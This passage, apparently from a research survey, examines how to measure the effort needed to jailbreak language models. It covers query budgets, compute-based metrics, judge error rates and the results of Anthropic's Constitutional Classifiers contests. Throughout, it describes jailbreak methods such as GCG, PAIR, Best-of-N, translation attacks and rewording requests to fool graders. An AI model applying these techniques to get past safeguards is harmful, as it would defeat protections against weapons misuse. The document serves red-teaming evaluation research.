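To break half the inputs, an attacker who knows which ones are easy makes 0 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 100 = 180 queries and ignores the rest. An attacker who cannot tell them apart also makes 100 queries on each of the five that do not break, for a total of 680. These counts exclude one initial query on each unaltered input. A report could truthfully give this classifier's work factor as zero, 100 queries per input or infinite, depending on which event it counts as a break.

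An attack success rate gives one point on this scale. AIcrowd's contest allowed 1,000 queries per image, a budget with which the attack would break seven of the ten inputs. The rate would also be 70% with a budget of 500 or 1,999, so it does not show how close the attacker is to breaking an eighth input.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was then the best defense against changes that alter each pixel by no more than a set amount. Nobody had broken it under that limit. The researchers ignored the limit and drew a line across each image at a random angle, which leaves the digit readable. They needed a median of 6 queries to find an error.

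AIcrowd's rules required every classifier to always give the same answer to the same image, so a given attack takes the same amount of work on an input every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the work needed to break a request varies from one run to the next. A budget for a language model therefore needs a stated probability of success, even when the claim concerns a single request.

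### Why an average misleads

The average number of queries needed to make the ten inputs fail is infinite, because one of them never fails. Without that input, the average is 12,880 / 9, or about 1,431 queries, although seven of the nine remaining inputs took 500 or fewer.

Leaving failed attacks out of the average can also make a better defense look worse. Suppose the developers improve the classifier so that the attack also never succeeds on the input that used to take 10,000 queries. The average over the remaining eight inputs drops to 360, as if the classifier had become four times easier to break. The quantiles describe the change correctly, since b(0.5) is still 100 and b(0.9) has risen from 10,000 to infinity.

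Bonneau had the same problem with passwords, where a handful of random strings made the average enormous. His solution was a second measure, α-guesswork, which lets the attacker stop on an account after the guess that opens it and give up on the hardest accounts. If μ is the α-work-factor and λ is the share of accounts that μ guesses break, then

G(α) = (1 − λ) · μ + Σ pᵢ · i, summed from i = 1 to μ

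The first term covers accounts on which the attacker uses the whole budget without success, and the sum covers the accounts the attacker gets into. The Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *The science of password guessing* (2012) explains the two extremes of α, where 1 describes an attacker who never gives up and 0 describes one who targets only the weakest users.

For half of the ten inputs, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 100 + 180 / 10 = 68 queries. The attacker makes this many queries per input on average, counting failures, and at most 100 on any one input.

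*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, divides the average effort by the success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak. In the example this is 68 / 0.5 = 136 queries. The figure depends heavily on when the attacker gives up. With a limit of 10 queries per input, each success takes an average of 45 queries, and with a limit of 10,000 it takes about 2,542. An attacker who wants as many successes as possible from a given number of queries should therefore give up early and move on to other inputs. *TRACE* also divides the effort per success for a defended model by that for the undefended one, and this ratio can change with the limit too.

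*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows a method from medical statistics for trials that end while some patients are still alive. It treats the number of strategies tried before the first jailbreak as a survival time, which is infinite for requests that are never broken. It then plots the share of requests broken after each number of strategies and summarizes the curve by the area under it up to a fixed limit. One can apply the same idea to the ten inputs by replacing every query count above the limit with the limit itself. The average is then 388 queries with a limit of 1,000 and 2,288 with a limit of 10,000. Both averages are finite, but they mean little unless the limit is reported with them.

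### Paying once or paying for every input

These figures assume that the attacker starts afresh on each input, but some alterations work on many. An adversarial patch, for instance, is a printed pattern that misleads a classifier in whatever scene it appears. If finding the pattern costs K queries and applying it costs r queries each time, the cost per input over n inputs is

K / n + r

Suppose that finding a pattern takes 50,000 queries, and that the pattern then fools the classifier on half of all inputs without further queries. For ten inputs, this takes 5,000 queries each, while the separate attacks in the example break half the inputs with 68 queries each. For 10,000 similar inputs, the pattern takes only 5 queries each. The two methods take the same number of queries at about 735 inputs. A work factor stated per input can therefore badly overestimate the effort of an attacker who plans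 to use one method many times, so a claim should give the one-off effort separately.

Attackers can also run the compute-intensive part of an attack on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with GCG, which adjusts a string of characters piece by piece and needs access to a model's internal workings. Providers of closed models don't give that access, so the team ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and sent the resulting strings to the much larger Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model.

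The attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the small model and on 15% against the larger one. The share rose quickly over the first few steps, then levelled off. Using another model broke some requests with little work, but in this test it never broke half of them, however much work was spent.

### Measuring the computation needed for half the requests

Ehghaghi and colleagues' measure, which the first section introduced, is a fraction event with computation as the unit. After λ queries per request, up to a maximum of ten, they record R(λ), the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and C(λ), the average number of floating-point operations spent per request so far. Plotting R against C gives what they call a risk-compute curve. The computation needed to reach a chosen share τ is then

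C@τ = min { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ τ }

They set τ at 0.5 and record infinity if the attack never reaches it. C(λ) includes the computation spent on requests where the attack failed, so it corresponds to the 68 in the ten-input example, not the 100.

Counting operations makes very different attacks comparable. GCG tries 128 candidate strings on the model in each step, while a simpler attack sends a single prompt, yet both count as one query. The operation count also doesn't depend on the hardware, and one can convert it into electricity or money for a particular machine.

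The study covered ten models and three attacks. Besides GCG, it used PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight preset ways to disguise a request, such as role-play or Base64. The main results come from 200 harmful requests, with ten runs of each combination and a language model as the judge.

Four of the models are successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The base version has had no training as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives C@0.5 in trillions of operations per request, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

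| Version | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| SFT | ∞ (31%) | ∞ (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The SFT version resists all three attacks best, and the later training stages undo part of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that these stages used too few adversarial examples, or rewarded answers in a way that made careful refusals less important.

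Although the SFT version's figure under GCG is infinite, the attack still got harmful answers to 31% of the requests, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one. The contrast between ∞ and 521.2 also depends on the threshold. At 30%, the SFT version's figure would be finite, and at 60%, the figures for the DPO and RLVR versions would also be infinite. JailBroken succeeded on almost exactly half of the requests to the SFT version, so a slightly worse run would have changed 52.4 to infinity as well.

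Ten steps is also very few for GCG. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran it for 250 steps and mention attacks that run for 500. An infinite figure here means only that GCG had not succeeded on half the requests within ten steps.

A statement of a model's work factor, as opposed to the work one attack takes, should use the lowest figure in each row. JailBroken has the lowest figure throughout, at 52.4 for the SFT version and 40.9 for the DPO version. By this measure, the SFT version takes about 1.3 times as much work to break as the DPO version. These figures are upper bounds, because none of the three attacks adapts to a particular defense. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 defenses over 90% of the time, although the original reports had put the success rate near zero.

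For some pairs of models, which one is harder to break depends on the threshold chosen. SafeRL is a variant of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further for safety. The PAIR attack took 31.3 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests against the original and 44.8 trillion against SafeRL. At low budgets, however, the original resisted better, so an attacker who planned to make only a few attempts would have found SafeRL the easier target.

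The extra training made the model more vulnerable to GCG at every budget. The attack's success rate after ten queries rose from 36% to 67%, and C@0.5 fell from infinity to 189.0 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to SafeRL's training on natural-language prompts, which don't resemble the strings GCG produces.

Measuring an attack by its computation can also mislead. C@0.5 under GCG rose twentyfold, from 20.0 to 399.7 trillion, between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much computation, and most of the increase would appear even if the attack needed no more steps. JailBroken's figure rose only from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. Someone who attacks a commercial model pays the provider's prices, however much computation the provider uses.

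### Discounting slow successes

Menon and Cheng propose a single score that combines success with effort. They count calls to the model under attack, on the grounds that every additional call gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker and step in. A request that never yields scores 0. One that yields after K additional calls, out of a maximum of N, scores

1 − c · (K / N)²

With c set at 0.2, every success scores between 0.8 and 1. The cost-aware success rate is the average score over all requests, and it equals the ordinary success rate for an attack that makes only one call.

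Menon and Cheng tested three attacks on three open models with 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna, GCG's ordinary rate was 54% and its cost-aware rate was 45.3%. PAIR's rates fell from 17% to 13.6% on Vicuna, from 31% to 24.8% on Mistral and from 60% to 48% on Zephyr. All three of PAIR's cost-aware rates are exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate, which is what the formula gives when every success takes the full penalty. Menon and Cheng note that PAIR always ran for its full 20 steps, which explains the drop more simply than their suggestion that PAIR loses more because its steps are more costly. PAIR's cost-aware rate therefore adds no information to its ordinary rate.

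The penalty also depends on a maximum that differs between attacks. Ten extra calls lower the value of a success by 0.05 when the maximum is 20, as it was for PAIR, but by only 0.0003 when it is 250, as it was for GCG. A provider watching for suspicious activity would see ten extra calls in both cases. If an attacker runs GCG on a private copy of an open model, no provider can see the calls.

Because the score combines two quantities, quite different results can have the same score. An attack that succeeds immediately on 80% of requests scores 0.80, and so does one that succeeds on every request but only at the last possible call. Menon and Cheng therefore recommend also reporting the ordinary success rate, which is 80% for the first attack and 100% for the second.

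Even together, the two figures can leave out most of what an attacker would want to know. With a maximum of 10,000 calls, the ten inputs in the earlier example have an ordinary rate of 0.90 and a cost-aware rate of 0.88. Ten other inputs, nine of which fail after 3,400 queries each and one of which never fails, have the same two rates. Getting one error takes no queries on the original ten and 3,400 on the others. Getting errors on half the inputs takes a budget of 100 queries per input on the original ten and 3,400 per input on the others.

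## One harmful answer from a language model

Like an existential forgery, a single harmful answer may do no damage. A harmful answer is also harder to define than a wrong label, because people often disagree about whether a page of text is harmful but rarely about whether a photograph shows a cat.

### No formal definition and no limit on inputs

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on attacks and defenses is harder with language models than it was with image classifiers, where progress was already slow. Two of their reasons concern what counts as a break.

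First, "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers began with crude substitutes, such as searching answers for refusal phrases, and later used another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues call using a model this way circular, because it relies on one model to define what another must not do.

The second is that nobody has found a sensible limit on the attacker's inputs. With photographs, replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label, so researchers allow only small changes that leave the label the same. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt was. Attackers may use role-play, strings of gibberish or very long prompts, and some studies also let them retrain the model. Without any limit, even asking the model to repeat a harmful text would count as an attack.

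People can agree in practice on what counts as a break, even without a formal definition. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes 400 answers that three people each labeled as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

But people's agreement depends on the instructions they are given. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, labelers counted an answer's instructions as harmful if the model was complying, even if the instructions would fail in practice. JailMeter, one of the judges Mu tested, requires a sufficiently complete answer. Each study can define its own event and check for it, but two studies may then report figures for different events. Rando and colleagues' first objection is therefore a stronger argument against comparing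 claims than against making one.

A work factor does not need a limit on inputs either, because it is the least work over every input the attacker could use. The bird-or-bicycle contest also let attackers submit any image and relied on people to judge it. The definition of a break can exclude requests to repeat a text by counting an answer only if it contains something harmful that the attacker did not supply, just as the forgery game excludes messages the signer has already signed.

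The lack of a limit makes it hard to find the best attack. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find worse failures in language models than automated search does, whereas for image classifiers the automated attacks were stronger. A measured work factor may therefore be far too high, and nobody knows by how much, which is the most serious problem their argument raises for work factor claims.

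They also consider the view that newer models are harder to attack, and reply that this is progress against typical attacks, while the worst case has barely improved. By that standard, a model fails if any attack works. A work factor would show an improvement if the best attack went from taking ten minutes to ten days, even though the model still breaks.

### How judges decide, and what they get wrong

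The stated work factor is too low if the judge counts a failed attempt as a success (a false positive), and too high if it counts a successful attempt as a failure (a false negative).

The oldest method searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it does not check whether the model answered the request. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Phrase matching counted the attack as successful against the model Vicuna on all 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues read one answer to each request and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

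Most of phrase matching's errors are false positives, but it also misses real successes, such as when a model apologizes and then helps anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored zero on every model under phrase matching, which would imply an infinite work factor, but up to 43% under another judge.

Researchers increasingly ask a language model for the verdict. Mu compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, running five of them on the same underlying model. One, JailbreakBench, asks for a single overall verdict. On a set of 330 answers that contained no outright refusals, it agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it passed 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the success rate,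 which comes out at 26% instead of 22%, but either kind can mislead someone who needs to know whether a particular request was broken.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for automated judges. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining them did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

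The selection makes these judges look worse than they would on ordinary test results, because it leaves out the plain refusals they would have classified correctly. Still, any claim of a break rests on the flagged answers. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that judges based on GPT-4 overestimate the success rate by 27% on average.

If a judge makes different errors on different models, it can also rank them wrongly. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected success rate is then

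t · α + f · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first model, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors differ between the models.

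A model judge can also make the work factor too high. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense whose output filter resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because the filter blocks the harmful outputs the judge would detect and lets through only those it would miss.

Some judges follow a scoring scheme instead of giving one verdict. StrongREJECT first checks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. If s and c are the two ratings, an answer that is not a refusal scores

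(s + c − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, so ratings of 3 and 3 fail while 3 and 4 pass. The judge is instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which favors false positives. An answer can also be convincing without being correct.

Splitting the judgment into parts seems to help. On the 330 answers, StrongREJECT agreed with people 93.0% of the time. JADES, which divides each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed 95.2% of the time and wrongly passed 3.9% of the failures. One of Mu's two datasets came from the team that built JADES and the other from the team that built another of the judges, but JADES came first on both.

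*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the content that an answer to each of 200 harmful requests must contain. Each list has 4.3 items on average, covering what an attacker would need to know about and the steps to take. A language model only checks which items appear in the answer, and the score is the share it finds. This reduced the variance between judge models by at least 76% compared with earlier methods. The best of the ten attacks tested scored about 30%, although earlier papers had claimed success rates above 90% for some attacks.

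The stricter judging explains only part of that drop, because Huang and colleagues also rewrote most of the requests and excluded those that models answer without any attack. The 30% is also an average of partial scores. The attack could have got complete answers to three requests in ten, or only 30% of the required content for every request. Turning the scores into a break event requires a threshold.

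A list of required content mainly produces false negatives. An answer that achieves the same goal by a method not on the list gets no credit. Huang and colleagues also cut answers off after 512 tokens (pieces of words), so anything later gets no credit either. Both problems make the stated work factor too high. Because all items have equal weight, an answer can also score well while lacking the one that matters.

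Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would produce a useful design. As graders, they are likely to count confident nonsense as a break, which makes the stated work factor too low. The labelers hired for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and the researchers agreed with them on 95% of the 90 labels they checked. But both groups were judging whether the model complied, and it takes an expert to judge whether an answer is correct or useful.

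An automated attack may produce 10,000 answers to a single request, and experts can read only a small part of them. Researchers therefore tend to use a program to select the promising answers first, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did for its own labelers. The experts never see a success that the program misses, so the work factor comes out too high even if they make no mistakes.

### A 2% false-positive rate

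Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, a lower rate than any of the six judges in Mu's comparison. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, an average of 20 will still look like breaks. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that none of the attempts looks like a break is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 600 million.

The effect on the success rate depends on how the attacker spreads the attempts, because a request counts as broken if any one of its answers passes:

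| Requests | Attempts per request | Requests that appear broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 50 | 64% |
| 10 | 100 | 87% |

If the judge always misreads the same kind of answer, its mistakes will cluster on certain requests, and fewer requests will appear broken.

The two kinds of error do not affect the work factor equally. If an attack succeeds with probability q per attempt, it takes 1/q attempts on average. With an imperfect judge, the apparent number is

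1 / (t · q + f · (1 − q))

Suppose that breaking a model takes 10,000 attempts on average. With a judge that has no false positives but misses a quarter of the successes, the measured work factor would be about 13,300. With a judge that catches every success but counts 2% of the failures as successes, it would be about 50. Even a perfectly safe model would appear to break after an average of 50 attempts with that second judge, so no model could show a higher work factor.

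Attacks that rely on many attempts benefit most from a judge's errors. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, samples many answers, and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate. When the paper multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people considered harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest.

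They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer independently has a 22% chance of being a real success, it takes 13 to be 95% sure that at least one is real. For a claim about a single harmful answer, though, it is simpler to have someone read the flagged answers. In the example with 10,000 attempts, the judge would flag about 201, and a person could look through them for the real one.

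### At least once in k tries, or on most tries

Even with a perfect judge, "the attack works" can mean two things. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, and the tries are independent:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Chance that more than half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 69 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 299 | 95% | practically 0 |

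A prompt that gets a harmful answer on 1% of tries has about a 95% chance of getting at least one in 299 tries, even though it fails on the other 99%. A prompt that succeeds on 60% of tries usually works. More than half of the tries succeed in 65% of runs of three tries, and in over 99.9% of runs of 299.

Success on most tries is the stronger event, since it implies at least one success. One success is enough for an attacker who can recognize a good answer and stop there. An attacker who cannot tell good answers from bad ones has no way to choose among the 299 answers. An attacker whose account the provider will soon close may not get 299 tries.

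Repeating a harmful request unchanged can be enough to get a language model to answer it. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in their original wording, 100 times each, at the default temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) of the software that ran the model. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests counted as broken was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

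Chouldechova and colleagues did much the same with 160 requests, 50 tries per request and a high temperature, and reached 83% without a jailbreak. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, and many of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent strength can come from the number of tries.

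The success rate for single tries does not determine the rate for many. If the single-try rate is 20% because one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate is still 20% after 49 tries. But if every request has a 20% chance on each try, nearly all succeed at least once in 49. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this when they raised the temperature. The single-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others that had practically never succeeded now occasionally did.

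### Comparing success rates across papers

One of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The new method sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings of the model and used a scoring program to pick the best of the 392. GCG got one answer per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is better.

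Papers also differ in the requests they use. The study of 17 jailbreaks used requests that were supposed to violate providers' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that clearly broke no rule. An answer to a permitted request is not a break, even if the judge counts it as one.

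Nguyen and colleagues looked for such effects in one experiment with eight attacks, three small open models, 50 requests and three judges. The average success rate over all attacks and models was 68.3% with phrase matching, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with the StrongREJECT instructions. The classifier and the StrongREJECT judge differed in more than strictness. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded in none of 150 cases according to the classifier and in 56 according to the StrongREJECT judge.

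The number of answers allowed per request also changed the ranking. On Vicuna, the story attack scored 32% with one answer, and an attack that keeps rewriting the request scored 64% with up to 25. When each could use at most five, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and did not check the StrongREJECT judge against human labels, so they do not claim statistical significance.

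Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers usually report an attack at its best setting. They propose two additional figures. One is the gap between the best and the average success rate, divided by the best. The other is union coverage, the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. They tested PAIR at nine settings and an attack that teaches the model a secret code at 36, using 100 requests:

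| Attack and model | Best setting | Average | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Secret code, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Secret code, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Secret code, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The average matters little to an attacker who already knows the best setting, but it matters more to one who has to find a good setting first, because that search is part of the work. Adding poor settings to the test lowers the average without making the model any safer.

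Maple and colleagues conclude from the union coverage that different settings break different requests, but coverage could also rise because each additional setting is another try. With one round of rewriting, PAIR's three prompt templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests to Mistral-7B. Together they broke 48%, close to the 49% expected if their successes were unrelated (1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76). Running the best template three times might have done as well, but we can't tell from the data because each setting got only one run per request.

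Judge errors also accumulate over the settings. If a judge wrongly passed 1.55% of failed attempts, union coverage after 36 attempts would be about 43%, the same as the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, even if every attempt failed. False positives at that rate cannot fully explain the figure, because one setting alone reached 17%. But the union is less certain than the individual rates it combines.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unchanged requests with as many tries as the attack gets, and plotting the share of requests broken against the number of tries. A reader could then compare two papers at the same number of tries, or see how many tries each attack needed to break half the requests. The papers would still need to use similar requests, and judges whose error rates had been measured on those attacks and models.

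## A universal jailbreak

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and produces highly detailed, specific harmful information. Such a jailbreak resembles a universal forgery, which gives the attacker a procedure for signing any message.

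To turn this into an event that anyone can check, a tester has to settle what counts as one method, which requests it must work on, what share of them it must work on (the universality threshold, τ), and how detailed the answers must be. Three other groups have published results for events of this kind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's later defenses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared models from four companies for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. The British government's testers describe their own attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. All four define the event differently:

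| Testers | Requests | Share one jailbreak must answer | Detail required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 10 | All | Half the score of a model without safeguards |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 8 | A majority by definition, but all in the main results | Half the score of a model without safeguards |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 per domain | 75% | Half of the harmful items on a list, in a compliant and relevant answer |
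| UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | A "high rate" | Accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards |

What counts as one method is the least clear part. If automation is allowed, a program that tries many settings of an attack in turn is arguably a single method. Such a program would make Maple and colleagues' secret-code attack universal against Mistral-7B at any threshold, since for every request, at least one of the attack's 36 settings worked. Whether the program should count as one method depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before the provider closes the account.

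### Why developers chose this event

Sharma and colleagues were concerned about people without scientific training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that a model significantly helps such a person only if it meets three conditions. Its answers must be reliably accurate, because the person can't check them. It must help with the vast majority of the person's questions, because the work has many steps. And its answers must be detailed and specific, not general knowledge.

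They illustrate the second condition with a simplified model of a process with N sequential steps. The attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one, based on their most successful tester. If we simplify further and assume that every step needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing all N steps is 0.6ᴺ, or about 8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and 0.004% for twenty. A jailbreak that works on 95% of questions would get an attacker through all twenty steps 36% of the time.

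Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration, and it probably overstates the attacker's difficulty. In the model, the steps are independent and equally hard, but a real attacker can rephrase a question, switch to another jailbreak or look up a missing step elsewhere. Still, the model explains why someone trying to prevent this kind of harm would care more about a method that works on nearly everything than about a single answer.

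### Anthropic's prize contest

Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards that run outside the main model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a firm that runs such contests. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered all ten forbidden questions. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in accounts of the contest is the low end of that range.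 The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports and may be too high.

An automated judge compared each answer with a rubric, a list of key information found in answers from a version of the model without safeguards. For the prizes, an answer counted if it scored at least half as much as that version did on average. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, which required about the same level of detail as the unprotected model. The 113 reports that participants submitted give a different result for each event:

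| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Easiest question, half the detail | Over 30 reports |
| Hardest question, half the detail | 4 reports |
| More than six of the ten questions in one report, half the detail | 9 reports |
| All ten questions in one report, half the detail | None |
| More than five questions in one report, similar detail | None |
| Most questions any participant answered across all reports, similar detail | 6 |

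Anthropic's web page about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that answered all ten questions. The paper's summary says instead that nobody had extracted information at a similar level of detail across *most* of the questions. Both claims are correct, but nine reports answered most of the questions at half the detail, so the contest would have produced nine universal jailbreaks if the definition had required only that.

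One reason to discount those nine is that, as Sharma and colleagues found, the most successful participants had mainly exploited the judge. Some reworded a question until it sounded innocent, for instance by asking about a "protein" instead of a toxin. Others got the model to write answers so long that they matched many items on the rubric. The researchers believe the judge greatly overrated the usefulness of many high-scoring answers.

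They also excluded one report that had seemed to answer everything. Because of a software error, participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report makes sense for measuring how well the classifiers work, since they had flagged the answers. But an attacker would still have got the information, so a work factor for the whole system should count the report.

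The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a commercial product. For a second test, Anthropic built classifiers that needed less compute, covered only chemical weapons, and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Against 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, they reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This test required less detail than the first, since an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answers, including at least two harmful ones.

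The 4.4% therefore comes from a different system than the one that withstood the contest. It also measures a different event, because it is a share of prompts, and each successful prompt may have got only one answer. Sharma and colleagues also checked whether any single way of transforming a request had got answers to all ten questions. They found no such universal jailbreak, although hundreds of prompts got through the defense.

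### Four people passed, but only one with a universal jailbreak

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version with eight chemical-weapons questions to the public for a week. Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days.

Anthropic considered only one of the four participants' jailbreaks universal. A second was borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the last answer and change the jailbreak substantially for some other questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had offered $10,000 for the first complete pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak, and different people won the two prizes.

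A chart on the page shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count of participants presumably leaves out anyone who never did. Dividing the total effort by the number of successes gives three very different work factors for the same week:

| Event | People who achieved it | Total hours per success |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the first question | 339 | 11 |
| Passing all eight questions by any means | 4 | 925 |
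| Passing all eight with a universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 |

The figures of 925 and 3,700 hours are averages over all participants, so the people who succeeded may have spent far less time. The first question was also mild. It asked for safety precautions when handling a nerve agent, and DeepSeek's R1 model answered it without a jailbreak when the programmer Simon Willison asked.

Anthropic points out that two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. The attackers learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic calculated that a better version would have changed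 the outcome for only 0.26%.

The demonstration may seem to contradict the earlier contest, in which nobody succeeded. But no successes in 3,000 hours is weak evidence that success takes much longer than that. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

The chance of seeing no successes falls to 5% when rT, the success rate multiplied by the total hours, is about 3. With T = 3,000 hours, a rate of one success per 1,000 hours would give no successes about 5% of the time. The contest result is therefore compatible with a work factor of little more than 1,000 hours of total effort per success, and one success in 3,700 hours is well within the compatible range. The calculation treats all hours as equal, but some attackers are more skilled than others and everyone learns as the contest goes on.

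### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

When the results came out, Willison (2025) wrote in a blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers*, that he was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues reply that the process has many steps, so an attacker who gets three answers out of ten still can't complete it. They also took partial results into account. They scaled the prizes to the number of questions answered, paid out $95,000 in all, and published how many reports answered each question.

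The reply is convincing for an attacker who needs help with every step, but less so for a trained chemist who is stuck on one. How convincing it is also depends on which questions are chosen. If the three answers covered the only steps that are hard to look up, a partial jailbreak would give the attacker nearly everything they needed. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered.

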